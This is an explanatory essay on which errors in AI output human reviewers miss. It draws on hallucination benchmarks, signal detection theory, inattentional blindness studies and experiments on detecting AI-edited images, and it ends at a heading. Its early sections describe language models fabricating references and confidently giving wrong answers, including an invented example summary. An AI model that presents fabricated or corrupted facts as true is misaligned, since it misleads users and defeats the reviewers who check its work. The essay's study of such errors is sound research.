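# Which AI errors human reviewers miss, and what research on perception and belief explains

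## What reviewers are asked to catch, and how misses are measured

Human review of AI output means a person checks text or images from an AI system before anyone publishes them, acts on them or trains another system on them. The reviewer may be a lawyer reading a draft brief, a doctor signing a clinical note, an editor looking over an illustration, or a contractor grading a model's answers. Organisations rely on reviewers because language models, which write by predicting one word after another, still put false statements into fluent prose. How well reviewers protect against errors depends on what people notice and what they take on trust, both of which psychologists were studying long before AI text existed.

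Errors in AI text differ a good deal in how a reviewer could find them. The paragraph below is an invented example of an AI-written summary. In the example, a clinic manager gave a language model the clinic's annual report and asked for a short account of its vaccination reminders.

> *This example is invented.* The Marlow Street clinic began sending reminders for flu vaccination in 2019. Attendence rose by 12% in the first winter, and the clinic concluded that reminders raise vaccination rates. Hartley and Osei (2020), in the *Journal of Outpatient Messaging*, found a similar rise at nine other clinics. All of the reminders went out by text message, which kept costs low, and the third of them that went by post cost the clinic £400.

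There are five errors here. "Attendence" is a misspelling. The annual report gives the starting year as 2018. Hartley and Osei wrote no such article, and the journal does not exist. The clinic concluded that reminders raise vaccination rates among patients over 65, and the model dropped the last four words. The reminders cannot all have gone by text message if a third of them went by post.

### Errors on the page and errors against a source

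A reviewer who had only this paragraph could find the misspelling and the contradiction. These are errors visible on the page, which an attentive reader with ordinary knowledge could notice without looking anything up. The wrong year, the false reference and the dropped qualification look like correct text. They are errors visible only against a source, such as a record, a database, an original document or an earlier version. The same distinction applies to images. A viewer can see that a hand has six fingers, but would need a photograph of a real bridge to see that an image of it has an extra arch.

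Which errors a reviewer can notice depends on what the reviewer already knows. A nurse who worked at the clinic in 2018 might notice that the year is wrong. A reviewer can also notice an error without being able to correct it. The text itself shows that the two statements about text messages contradict each other, but the reviewer needs the annual report to find out which one is false.

Research on perception mostly concerns people's failure to see things in front of them, so it applies mainly to errors visible on the page. The wrong year can't be spotted from the page alone. A reviewer who misses it either never opened the report or opened it but compared the years badly, and failing to open the report has more to do with belief and effort than with eyesight.

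Errors also differ in what has happened to the information. The Hartley and Osei article is a fabrication, a specific detail with no basis in the source or the world. The year is a partial corruption, because the clinic did start sending reminders and the model altered one part of a true statement. A corrupted item can survive a check that would expose a fabricated one, since a reviewer who looks up a real article cited with one wrong author will find a near match and may stop there. An omission is the absence of information that should be in the output. The dropped qualification is a small omission that makes the claim false, because the sentence now covers every patient. Suppose the annual report also mentioned that the clinic had extended its opening hours that winter. Leaving this out would make the reminders look more effective than they were, even though every remaining sentence could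 be true.

Reviewers therefore have to check for omissions differently. Looking up each sentence of the draft can reveal fabrications and corruptions, but not the missing opening hours, because no sentence in the draft leads the reviewer to them. To find that omission, the reviewer has to start from the annual report and look for what the draft leaves out.

Researchers who study language models usually sort errors differently. Their general term is hallucination, which *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) defines as output that seems plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information. They usually divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add to it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) illustrates the intrinsic kind with a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration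 rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. A reader who had only the summary and did not know the history would not notice the error. But Cossio also counts logical inconsistencies within the output, and omissions of crucial details from a document, as intrinsic. The label is therefore a poor guide to what reviewers will miss, because it covers both the contradiction about text messages, which any careful reader can catch, and the wrong year, which nobody can catch without the report.

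| Error in the example | Where it shows | What happened | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attendence" | On the page | Slip of spelling | None |
| All by text, a third by post | On the page | Self-contradiction | Intrinsic, in Cossio's broad sense |
| 2019 for 2018 | Only against the annual report | Partial corruption | Intrinsic |
| "Among patients over 65" missing | Only against the annual report | Omission | Intrinsic |
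| Hartley and Osei (2020) | Only against a library database | Fabrication | Extrinsic |

Cossio also distinguishes faithfulness (the output adheres to the input) from factuality (the output is correct about the world). An output can meet one standard and fail the other. Shao reports that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's piece about microscopic bees powering computers. The answer was faithful to its source but false. A reviewer who compared it with the web page would have passed it, while one who relied on common sense without seeing the source would have objected.

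### How often current models still invent answers

Some errors are unavoidable in principle. Cossio sets out a proof that for any computable language model, there is some computable set of right answers on which the model errs infinitely often. The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation, to go through a list of models and construct a function from questions to correct answers that differs somewhere from each model's output. I would not give this result much weight.

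The proof uses a function chosen to make the models fail, and it gives no error rate for the questions people actually ask.

For a rate one has to test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of factual recall that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe. The models answer short, difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without documents or search tools, and under an instruction to answer only if confident. A second model grades the replies. Asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, a model that answers 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

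incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong, which is much smaller.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, so OpenAI's newer Astra model guesses more readily than the one before it. These rates can't safely be compared with figures from before October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set and removed the questions that had become too easy.

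The share of a model's definite answers that are wrong is closer to a reviewer's experience than these rates are. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) of 48, which with its rate of 50% implies about 65% correct and 17% wrong. Leaving partially correct answers aside, roughly one in fourteen of Carbon's definite answers was wrong, compared with one in five of Claude's.

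Errors may be much less frequent in ordinary drafts, because the test questions are deliberately hard and a model in ordinary use can often search or read a document. Shao cites a study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. The test also reveals little about omissions, since each answer is a single fact. In a separate test of questions about code, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor, and Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to answers that left out key facts.

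### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to object

A reviewer who flags 12 of 20 errors has a hit rate of 0.60 and a miss rate of 0.40. Neither number is a measure of skill, because anyone can reach a hit rate of 1 by objecting to every sentence. One also needs the false alarm rate, the share of correct material that the reviewer flags as wrong:

H = errors flagged / all errors

F = correct items flagged / all correct items

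Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, combines the two. Suppose that every claim arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. For correct claims the suspicion varies along a bell curve. For wrong claims it varies along a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right if the reviewer has any ability to tell them apart. The reviewer flags whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

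d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer flags wrong and correct claims at the same rate. A positive c means the reviewer leans toward accepting claims, and a negative c means the reviewer leans toward flagging them.

If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, the prevalence of errors is 2%. A reviewer with H = 0.60 and F = 0.05 catches 12 of the false claims, misses 8, and raises 49 false alarms among the 980 true ones. Since z(0.60) is about 0.253 and z(0.05) is about −1.645, d′ is about 1.90 and c is about 0.70. The table compares this reviewer with two others.

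| Reviewer | H | F | Caught | Missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Same sensitivity, neutral criterion | 0.829 | 0.171 | 17 | 3 | 168 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Cannot tell wrong from right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 49 | 0 | 1.64 |

The second reviewer is no better than the first at telling errors from correct work but objects more readily, which leads to five more catches and 119 more false alarms. To catch as many errors without the extra false alarms, a reviewer would need a d′ of about 2.6. The distinction matters in practice because a better view of the evidence can raise sensitivity, while a warning to be careful may only move the criterion, which also shifts when errors are rare. The third row shows what to expect when every error can be found only by checking a source and the reviewer never opens one, however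 carefully they read the page.

In the base case, the reviewer flags 61 claims, but only 12 of them are false, so about four in five flags waste someone's time. Of the 939 claims that pass, 8 are false, so review lowers the share of errors from 2% to about 0.9%.

Accuracy alone would not show any of this. The base-case reviewer judges 943 of the 1,000 claims correctly (94.3%), while someone who approved everything unread would score 98%. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of methods for checking language model output, that accuracy and similar measures can mislead when one label greatly outnumbers the other. Human review of mostly correct text is an extreme case of this imbalance.

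A single hit rate can mislead too. Suppose that a reviewer could find 12 of the 20 errors by reading the page and the other 8 only by checking a source. A reviewer who caught all 12 and none of the 8 would also have a hit rate of 0.60. Someone who saw only that number might recommend closer reading, even though the reviewer had already caught every error that reading could reveal. Researchers need to report hits separately for each kind of error and include enough errors of each kind to estimate those rates well. With only 20 errors in all, a measured hit rate of 0.60 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.39 to 0.78.

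### Why a list of missed errors is not enough

Much of what the public knows about failures of review comes from errors that got through. Shao, for instance, writes that fact-checking struggles with subtle hallucinations such as fake citations, citing a report on legal filings. Such cases show that reviewers sometimes miss invented references, but they cannot show that these are harder to catch than other errors.

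Suppose AI models write drafts containing 900 false references and 40 dropped qualifications. Reviewers remove 810 of the false references and restore 10 of the qualifications, so they miss 10% of the false references and 75% of the dropped qualifications. An audit of the published documents would still find more false references (90, compared with 30 dropped qualifications) because the models produced so many more of them.

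The number of errors of a given kind on such a list is a product:

errors on the list = errors in the drafts × miss rate × chance that someone finds the error later

The list supplies only the left-hand side of the equation. The last factor, the chance that someone later discovers a missed error, is probably much higher for false references, since anyone with a library database can expose one years afterwards. A missing qualifier such as "among patients over 65" may never be found, because someone would need both documents and a reason to compare them.

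To calculate the miss rate, a researcher needs to know which errors reviewers caught as well as which they missed. That means keeping the drafts from before the review, recording every flag, and having someone check the drafts thoroughly against their sources. Alternatively, the researcher can plant known mistakes in the material, called seeded errors, so that the total is certain from the start. The researcher also has to count the correct material, because the false alarm rate, and therefore d′, can't be calculated without it. Results from seeding apply only to errors like the ones the researcher thought to plant, so a high hit rate on seeded misspellings is no evidence that the same reviewers would notice a missing qualification.

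## Why people look at a visible error and do not see it

A reviewer can read that a clinic sent all its reminders by text message, then read that it sent a third of them by post, and not notice the contradiction. Psychologists have studied similar failures since the 1970s, mostly with pictures and films. The best-known kind is inattentional blindness, in which a person attending to one thing fails to notice something else that is fully visible but unexpected.

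Mack and Rock named this phenomenon in *Inattentional Blindness* (1998) and concluded that people consciously perceive nothing without attending to it. In their experiments, as described in *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, an extra object appeared with the cross, and the experimenters then asked whether participants had seen anything else. When the cross appeared where participants were looking and the object a little to one side, about 25% missed the object. When the two changed places, about 75% missed it, even though they were looking directly at it while attending to the cross.

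In a study from the 1970s by Neisser and Dube, 28 people watched a film of two basketball teams and pressed a key whenever one of the teams made a pass. During the film, a woman carrying an open umbrella walked across the screen for about four seconds. Only six viewers reported her, though people who watched without a task always noticed her. Simons and Chabris revived the method with an actor in a gorilla suit, who walked into the middle of the game, thumped her chest and left. About half of the viewers, who were counting passes by the team in white, did not notice the gorilla (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*). Some of those who missed it had looked right at it, according to Simons in *But Did You See the Gorilla?*

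### Radiologists who missed a gorilla in a scan

Experts doing a familiar task also miss clearly visible things. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, put a picture of a gorilla into a CT scan of a lung and had radiologists search the scan for nodules, which are small, white and round. The gorilla was large, black and easy to detect. Twenty of the 24 radiologists failed to report it, according to Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*.

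The researchers also used an eye tracker to record where the radiologists looked. According to Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, the radiologists almost always fixated on or near the gorilla. A failure to look in the right part of the scan therefore explains few of the misses.

The result is weaker evidence about reviewers than its fame suggests. Radiologists do not look for gorillas, whereas people reviewing AI output know that it may contain errors and that their job is to find them. Wolfe and colleagues concede this point in their 2017 paper on search, and note that the blindness disappears when viewers of the basketball film know to watch for a gorilla. Hults and colleagues define inattentional blindness to exclude misses by people who know that something might appear. Such people set aside some attention for it, so missing it is a failure of divided attention.

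Tests of working memory and attentional control predict how well people do when they know what might turn up, so an employer could in principle use them to select reviewers for that ability. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles, cited by Hults and colleagues, found little sign that such tests predict who will notice a truly unexpected object.

"Looked but failed to see" is a broader term that fits reviewers better. Road safety researchers coined it for drivers who insisted after a collision that they had looked at the place where the motorcyclist was. It covers the missed gorilla, but also the motorcyclist, whom drivers know to watch for, and the typo that a writer misses while looking for typos.

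### How a clear target gets lost

*Normal blindness* presents one model for all of these errors. The model covers a search from a single glance to the decision to stop looking, and people can miss the target at several points in between.

The eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and then jump to another. A person can identify a target without moving their eyes only if it falls within a region around that spot, called the functional visual field. The region shrinks when the target is small or the scene is cluttered. In Wolfe and colleagues' example, a search for a T among Ls, the region holds about 17 letters.

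Nobody can identify 17 letters in a quarter of a second. Researchers estimate search speed from how much longer people take when items are added to a display. A plausible rate for finding a T among Ls is 20 items a second, or four or five letters per fixation. The highest rate anyone would propose is 40 to 50 a second, or 8 to 12 letters per fixation. Even at 12, about five of the 17 go unidentified. Suppose each fixation takes in five of the 17 letters at random. A T among them then has a 29% chance of being selected in each fixation, and about a 35% chance of being missed in three fixations in a row.

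After a person selects an item, they still have to recognise it. Evidence for several possible identities builds up at once, noisily and at different speeds, and the person recognises the item when the evidence for one identity reaches a threshold. It takes less evidence to conclude that an item is a 3 than that it is a letter from the second half of the alphabet, and even more to conclude that it is something strange that doesn't belong there. That high threshold is useful most of the time because it stops people from seeing strange things that aren't there.

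The visual system can examine only a few items at once, so it needs a way to give up on those that are slow to identify. Wolfe and colleagues borrow Hawkins and Heathcote's idea of a timer for each item. If the timer runs out before any identity reaches its threshold, the visual system drops the item and takes up another. When the dropped item is the target, the person has looked at it and attended to it without recognising it. The timer presumably adapts to experience, shortening while quick decisions work and lengthening after too many mistakes.

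A separate rule determines when people stop searching. People looking for a T among Ls miss it on 5 to 10% of the trials that contain one, even though the letters stay in view until they answer. When targets are rare, both the threshold and the stopping rule shift, which makes misses more common.

Finally, people attend to things that share features with what they are looking for. A person looking for white nodules attends to small white things. This usually speeds up the search, but it draws attention away from any target that lacks the expected features, such as a black gorilla. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a set of five experiments in the journal *eLife*, includes an example. Participants counted how often squares of one colour bounced off the edges of a display that also held squares of another colour. When an unexpected shape crossed the screen, 29% missed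 it if it had the counted colour, compared with 87% if it had the ignored colour.

People rarely realise that they have only sampled a scene. The visual system also produces a rough summary of the whole scene, and people experience their best guess about what is there, without gaps where they failed to identify something. Wolfe and colleagues add that people are surprisingly bad at knowing where they have looked. A reviewer who says "I checked that paragraph" may be sincere and still have missed an error in it.

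If misses depend partly on luck, a person who misses a target once should often find it the next time. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe tested this in *Errors in visual search* by showing 20 students 300 displays of letters twice each. Someone who misses 10% of targets on each showing would miss the same target both times in only 1% of cases if the misses were random (0.10 × 0.10), but in up to 10% if something about the display caused them. With white letters on plain grey, the results almost exactly matched the prediction for random misses. With letters of varying contrast on a noisy background, students missed the same target twice more often than chance predicts, especially when it was faint. A second look therefore helps more with errors that are easy to see than with ones that are hard to make out.

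### Specific and broad targets

The timer for single items should matter most for targets that people are slow to recognise. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill had 12 people memorise three specific pictures, such as a particular rabbit, truck and spoon, along with three whole categories, such as masks, furniture and plants. They had to score 100% on a memory test before searching displays of 4 to 16 photographs. Half of the displays contained a target. Within the same blocks of trials, people missed 9% of the specific targets and 27% of the category targets.

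A second experiment, with another 12 people, varied how common each type was.

| Share of targets that were broad | Specific targets missed | Broad targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 80% | 17% | 14% |

The claim that people miss broad targets at seven times the rate of specific ones comes from the top row. The ratio is real, but it depends on the broad targets also being rare. In the bottom row, where broad targets were common, the difference between the two types was not statistically reliable.

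In a third experiment, some displays contained one target of each type. People missed only the broad target on 35% of these trials and only the specific one on 2%. They found both on 61.6%, almost exactly the product of the separate rates for each type, so finding the specific target neither distracted them from the broad one nor reminded them to look for it. When a display contained two broad targets, people found both 57% of the time, more than the 42% expected from the separate rates, as if finding the first had reminded them that there might be another.

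These participants knew they were looking for furniture, and a chair in a photograph is not hard to recognise. In the 2022 review, Wolfe and colleagues infer from error rates and response times that people probably attended to the broad targets as often as the specific ones, but dropped them too soon because recognising specific targets quickly had shortened the timer. The earlier paper explained the same results by people ending the whole search too early. Both accounts start from the fact that broad targets take longer to recognise, and the data do not clearly show which is correct.

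### Do people see more than they report?

Simons and Chabris describe an experiment by Becklen and Cervone that counts against an older doubt about people who say they noticed nothing, which was that they had seen the unexpected thing and forgotten it before anyone asked. When the film ran to its end, 35% of viewers reported the woman with the umbrella. When it stopped with her halfway across the court, so that she was in the last image they saw, only 7% did. If viewers had been forgetting her, more of them should have reported her when the film stopped early.

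The *eLife* experiments, which had more than 25,000 participants in total, raise a more serious doubt. They tested whether people who report noticing nothing still have some information about what they missed, and whether they are simply reluctant to say they noticed something. In the first experiment, a red line flashed beside the usual cross, and 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told participants there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had reported noticing nothing, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even the 204 people in a later experiment who were highly confident that they had seen nothing did better than chance as a group.

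To measure this reluctance, the experimenters also asked the question of people who were shown no extra object. Their answers give a false alarm rate, which makes it possible to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) for the group as a whole. The criterion was positive in all three experiments that included such people, meaning that participants leaned toward answering no. One can also calculate how many people would have missed the object with the same sensitivity but a neutral criterion.

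| Unexpected object | d′ | c | Missed | Missed if c were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue line, shown for 0.2 seconds | 1.81 | 0.31 | 28% | 18% |
| Black or white shape, shown for 5 seconds | 1.33 | 0.85 | 57% | 25% |
| Orange or green shape, shown for 5 seconds | 2.01 | 0.45 | 29% | 16% |

By this estimate, reluctance to report accounts for between a third and just over half of the misses. The figures in the last column are rough because the calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width and treats thousands of people who each answered once as a single observer.

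People who reported noticing nothing also picked up little information about the objects, particularly those that stayed in view. For the orange and green shapes, their sensitivity (d′) was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape, and they showed no reliable sensitivity to location. An unbiased person with a d′ of 0.12 would name the right one of two colours about 52% of the time. So the experiments count against Mack and Rock's claim that nothing gets through without attention, but they are consistent with people ordinarily missing a great deal.

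In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, a reply to *Normal blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) separate failures of perception from later failures in memory or in the decision to speak up. The right remedy depends on which failure occurred. If people set too strict a standard for objecting, instructions or incentives can shift it. If they forget what they saw, rehearsal or a well-chosen cue may help. If the trouble lies in perception, a warning does little, and the display or the way people search it has to change. Nartker and colleagues think both kinds of failure contribute to inattentional blindness, since inattention weakens the evidence and people then require a lot of it before they report seeing something.

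Some errors that reviewers seem to miss may therefore be ones they had doubts about but did not report. If reviewers shifted their criterion to report more of these doubts, they would also make more false reports. In the experiment with orange and green shapes, a neutral criterion would have raised false reports from 7% to 16%. Real reviews also can't use the experimenters' follow-up question, "was it on the left or the right?", because the person asking must already know that there was something to see.

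### The argument from perception to AI review

An argument from these findings to the review of AI output needs four premises:

1. A reviewer fully takes in only a sample of what is in front of them.
2. What the reviewer expects, and has set out to find, guides the sampling and sets how much evidence an objection needs.
3. Claims in a text behave in these respects like objects in a scene.
4. AI models produce what reviewers expect, including when they are wrong.

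If all four premises hold, reviewers will let through many AI errors that are visible on the page and believe they have checked them. Some of the premises have much stronger support than others.

Research on pictures and displays has firmly established that people take in only a sample of what is in front of them. The *eLife* results qualify this slightly, because people can still register a little of what they fail to report.

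There is also good evidence that expectations and instructions steer the sampling. Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021), in *Jurassic Mark*, showed people a series of scatterplots, in two of which the green dots formed a dinosaur. Among people asked to judge the slope of a set of blue crosses, 14 of 15 missed the dinosaur when each plot stayed up for one second, and 11 of 18 missed it at two and a half seconds. Among people told only to watch for anything unusual, 5 of 20 and 2 of 19 missed it. Part of this difference comes from readiness to say yes. At the slower speed, five of the 17 people in the second group who reported a dinosaur also reported a gorilla that wasn't there. But even if we discount everyone who reported things that weren't there, 12 of the 19 people watching for anything unusual saw the dinosaur, compared with 5 of the 18 judging the slope.

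The mixed search experiments are a reason for caution about telling reviewers to look for anything wrong, which is about as broad as a target can be. When people in those experiments searched for specific and broad targets together, detection of the broad targets suffered. Instructions to check the dates and the references, and to flag any other problem, combine targets in the same way. Simons found something similar when viewers who already knew about the gorilla watched for it in a sequel to the film and overlooked other unexpected events.

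Extending these findings from objects to claims is an analogy that needs its own evidence. A person who attends to the location of a T for long enough will recognise it, but the contradiction in the clinic summary is between two statements. Each is fine by itself, so a reader has to remember the first while reading the second. People also read text one line after another, so the figures for how many letters they identify at a glance are weak evidence of how many claims they weigh. Boger and colleagues left conceptual anomalies, such as data in which a child is older than their parent, to future work.

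The closest test with text is *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), in which 90 physicians read four radiology reports written by people, not AI. The physicians had three minutes per report and were asked to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 44 of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* about not blinking, and 33 of them flagged it. For the other 46, it stated that the patient's pupils reacted normally to light, which is a standard finding from a physical examination but makes no sense among the results of a scan. Only 10 of those 46 flagged it. Colleagues of the researchers who knew to look for the inserted text found it easily.

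An error that sounded like the surrounding text went unreported far more often than one that did not, as the argument predicts. But differences in noticing may not explain the whole gap. The physicians were listing abnormalities, and normal pupils are not one, so a physician could have thought the sentence odd and written nothing. Kates and colleagues did not ask directly whether anyone had seen it and acknowledge that they may have underestimated detection as a result, so the 10 of 46 is better read as a minimum.

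None of these experiments provides evidence for the premise about the models. The premise is plausible, because a system that writes by predicting the next word should tend toward wording that is usual in its context. Shao's definition of hallucination can't support the premise, because seeming plausible is already part of the definition. To test it, readers would need to rate how surprising they find errors from AI drafts and human drafts on the same subject, with the errors matched for kind and for whether they are visible on the page.

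Even if AI errors do turn out to be less surprising, the argument applies only to errors that are plainly wrong on the page but fit their surroundings well enough to escape notice. Examples include the contradiction about text messages, a sixth finger on a hand in the background of an image, and an alteration that an AI model makes to a photograph while editing another part of it. The argument does not cover errors like the false starting year, which a reviewer can detect only by checking a source.

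## Altered images and rewritten documents

Suppose a publisher asks an image model to remove a passer-by from a photograph of a railway station, and the model also alters the station clock. A reviewer who has only the new picture could catch a missing hour hand, because the clock would look wrong, but would need to compare it with the original to tell that the hands had moved from five past nine to ten past four.

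### Edits that people look at and accept

In Deng's (2026) *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, 59 people viewed 60 photographs online, one at a time, and judged whether AI had modified each one while their webcams tracked their gaze. In some photographs, an AI model had replaced one object. The replacement took up either 5 to 10% of the picture or 25 to 40%, and it either suited the scene or did not. In a photograph of a dog and a bed, for example, the small edits turned the dog into a cat or a toaster, and the large ones turned the bed into a leather ottoman or a surfboard. Participants knew to look for edits, so a miss here is not inattentional blindness in the strict sense.

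If an out-of-place object is also badly drawn, people might notice the poor drawing rather than that the object doesn't belong. To guard against this, Deng had a language model search each picture for the edited region, without any hint of what had changed, and then score the picture for visible defects. Deng regenerated the pictures that failed.

Participants directed about 60% of their gaze at the large edits and 16% at the small ones. Much of this difference follows from size alone, because a random gaze would land on a larger area more often. Deng therefore divided each edit's share of gaze by its share of the picture, and by that measure the small edits attracted more attention. Whether the object suited the scene had no detectable effect on gaze.

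Implausibility did affect judgement. In Deng's statistical model, the coefficient for an implausible edit was 0.774, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 (e^0.774). On this estimate, someone who recognised 40% of the plausible edits would recognise about 59% of the implausible ones. When participants had looked at the edited area, implausibility almost halved the odds of a miss. The results fit Wolfe's model of visual search, which separates selecting an item from recognising it.

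Deng's sample sizes also suggest that most misses happened after the participant had looked at the edit. Participants looked at the edited area in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with an edited picture. The response-time analysis, which covers only correct answers, has 841 trials. If those are all the correct answers, participants missed 863 edits, about half. They failed to look at only 323, so they missed at least 540 edits (63% of the misses) after looking at them.

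These figures have several limitations. Webcams track gaze imprecisely, and about one in eight gaze samples fell outside the picture, so some people recorded as looking at a small edit may have been looking at something nearby. The statistical models allowed for differences between people but not between pictures, which tends to make effects seem more certain than they are. Deng tested twelve effects, and only three remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: size on gaze, plausibility on judgement, and plausibility on misses after looking. Large edits also seemed to raise the odds of a correct answer by about 30%, but this effect was not significant after the correction and did not appear in an earlier analysis that used a different kind of model. Together, size and plausibility predicted only about a quarter of the variation between pictures in how often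 people looked at an edit but missed it.

Deng's analysis also leaves out the unedited photographs, so it gives no false alarm rate. Without one, we can't tell whether people call any strange picture fake, including a genuine photograph of a toaster on a bed. There is some evidence that they do. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed an online game in which about 12,500 people judged real and AI-generated pictures in August 2024. Three pictures had success rates below 20%, and all three were real. The hardest, which 12.6% of players got right, showed US troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, under a helicopter whose blades looked still because of a fast shutter speed. Some of the higher detection rate for implausible edits may therefore come from people being more willing to call strange pictures fake, rather than being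 better at telling them from real ones.

The same game included photographs in which a model had replaced one object. Roca and colleagues had another model describe the object and generated the replacement from that description, so most replacements should have suited the scene. Players recognised fewer than half of these pictures as altered, compared with 63% of all the AI images. The comparison is only approximate because they did not match picture quality across types, but it agrees with Deng's result.

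Results from an older pair of experiments are less consistent. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) edited photographs by hand. Some changes were physically possible, such as whitened teeth or a boat added to a river. Others were impossible, such as a face lit from the opposite side to the rest of the scene. In the first experiment, 707 people detected the impossible changes more often. In the second, which used new photographs, 659 people detected the possible changes more often.

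"Implausible" probably means different things in the two studies. Anyone can see that a toaster does not belong where a dog should be. A viewer can tell that the light on a face is impossible only by working out where the light in the rest of the picture comes from, and few people look at photographs that way. Nightingale and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo in which people almost always detected shadows that ran in opposite directions, but did little better than chance when the inconsistency was slight. Whether people notice an error seems to depend on whether it conflicts with something they are already thinking about, and a physically impossible detail may not.

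Nightingale and colleagues also asked people where the change was. In the first experiment, people who had said that a photograph was altered chose the right part of it 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 24%. In the second experiment, everyone had to choose a part of the picture, including those who thought it was genuine. They were right 56% of the time, 39 points better than guessing, but were only 12 points better than guessing at judging whether the photograph was altered at all. The difference between these margins depends on how one estimates the success rate of guessing, since people may never choose some parts, such as an empty patch of sky. Still, it suggests that people who judge an altered picture to be genuine often have some idea of which part looks wrong.

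### Which flaws people notice in generated pictures

In most experiments with AI images, participants judge whether a picture is a photograph or AI-generated. Someone reviewing an AI illustration already knows the answer. A participant can also answer correctly because the skin looks waxy, without noticing a sixth finger. These experiments are indirect evidence about reviewers, but they help show which flaws people find hard to notice and how much it helps to have more time.

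For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected about 750,000 judgements from 50,000 visitors to a website in 2024. For the main phase, they chose the 450 most convincing of more than 3,000 pictures they had made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the real photographs.

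The researchers then marked the flaws in the 218 generated pictures that visitors recognised less than 80% of the time. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and overlong necks. Stylistic flaws include waxy skin and cinematic lighting. Functional flaws include garbled lettering and objects that could not work or hold together, such as a tennis racket with slack strings or a rucksack strap that merges into a jacket. Too few pictures had violations of physics (20) or social context (12) to compare accuracy on them.

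| Kind of flaw | Pictures with the flaw | Average accuracy | Pictures with accuracy of 40–60% | Gain from 1 second to unlimited time | Comments mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 51% | 65.0% | 21% | 11 points | 61% |
| Stylistic | 39% | 64.9% | 22% | 11 points | 30% |
| Functional | 59% | 64.1% | 33% | 18 points | 21% |
| Physics | 9% | Not given | Not given | Not given | 15% |
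| Social context | 6% | Not given | Not given | Not given | 4% |

Average accuracy was almost the same for the three common kinds of flaw. But a third of the pictures with functional flaws came close to fooling people completely, compared with about a fifth of the others, and viewers needed more time to judge them correctly. Many pictures had more than one flaw, so these figures don't measure how often people noticed a particular one.

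Visitors' comments on why they thought a picture was fake give a better idea of what they noticed. Visitors mentioned anatomy about three times as often as function, even though functional flaws were more common in the pictures the researchers marked. The comparison is rough, since the comments also cover easier pictures and a language model sorted them by topic. But it suggests that people check faces and hands first and give less attention to the racket or the strap, as someone with a search target in mind would.

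Kamali and colleagues also randomly limited the viewing time. Visitors recognised 72% of the generated pictures after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty, beyond which more time hardly helped. On real photographs, accuracy stopped improving after five seconds. Accuracy changed far more on some pictures, and on one it rose from 44% at one second to 82% at twenty.

Studies that let people choose their own viewing time give conflicting results. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found that the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, were right 72% of the time. The slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. Nightingale and colleagues also found that fast answers were more accurate, but *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that accuracy rose with viewing time. People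 in these studies may have looked longer simply because a picture was hard. Kamali and colleagues avoided this problem by setting time limits at random, so their study is the best evidence that a few more seconds help.

### Newer image models

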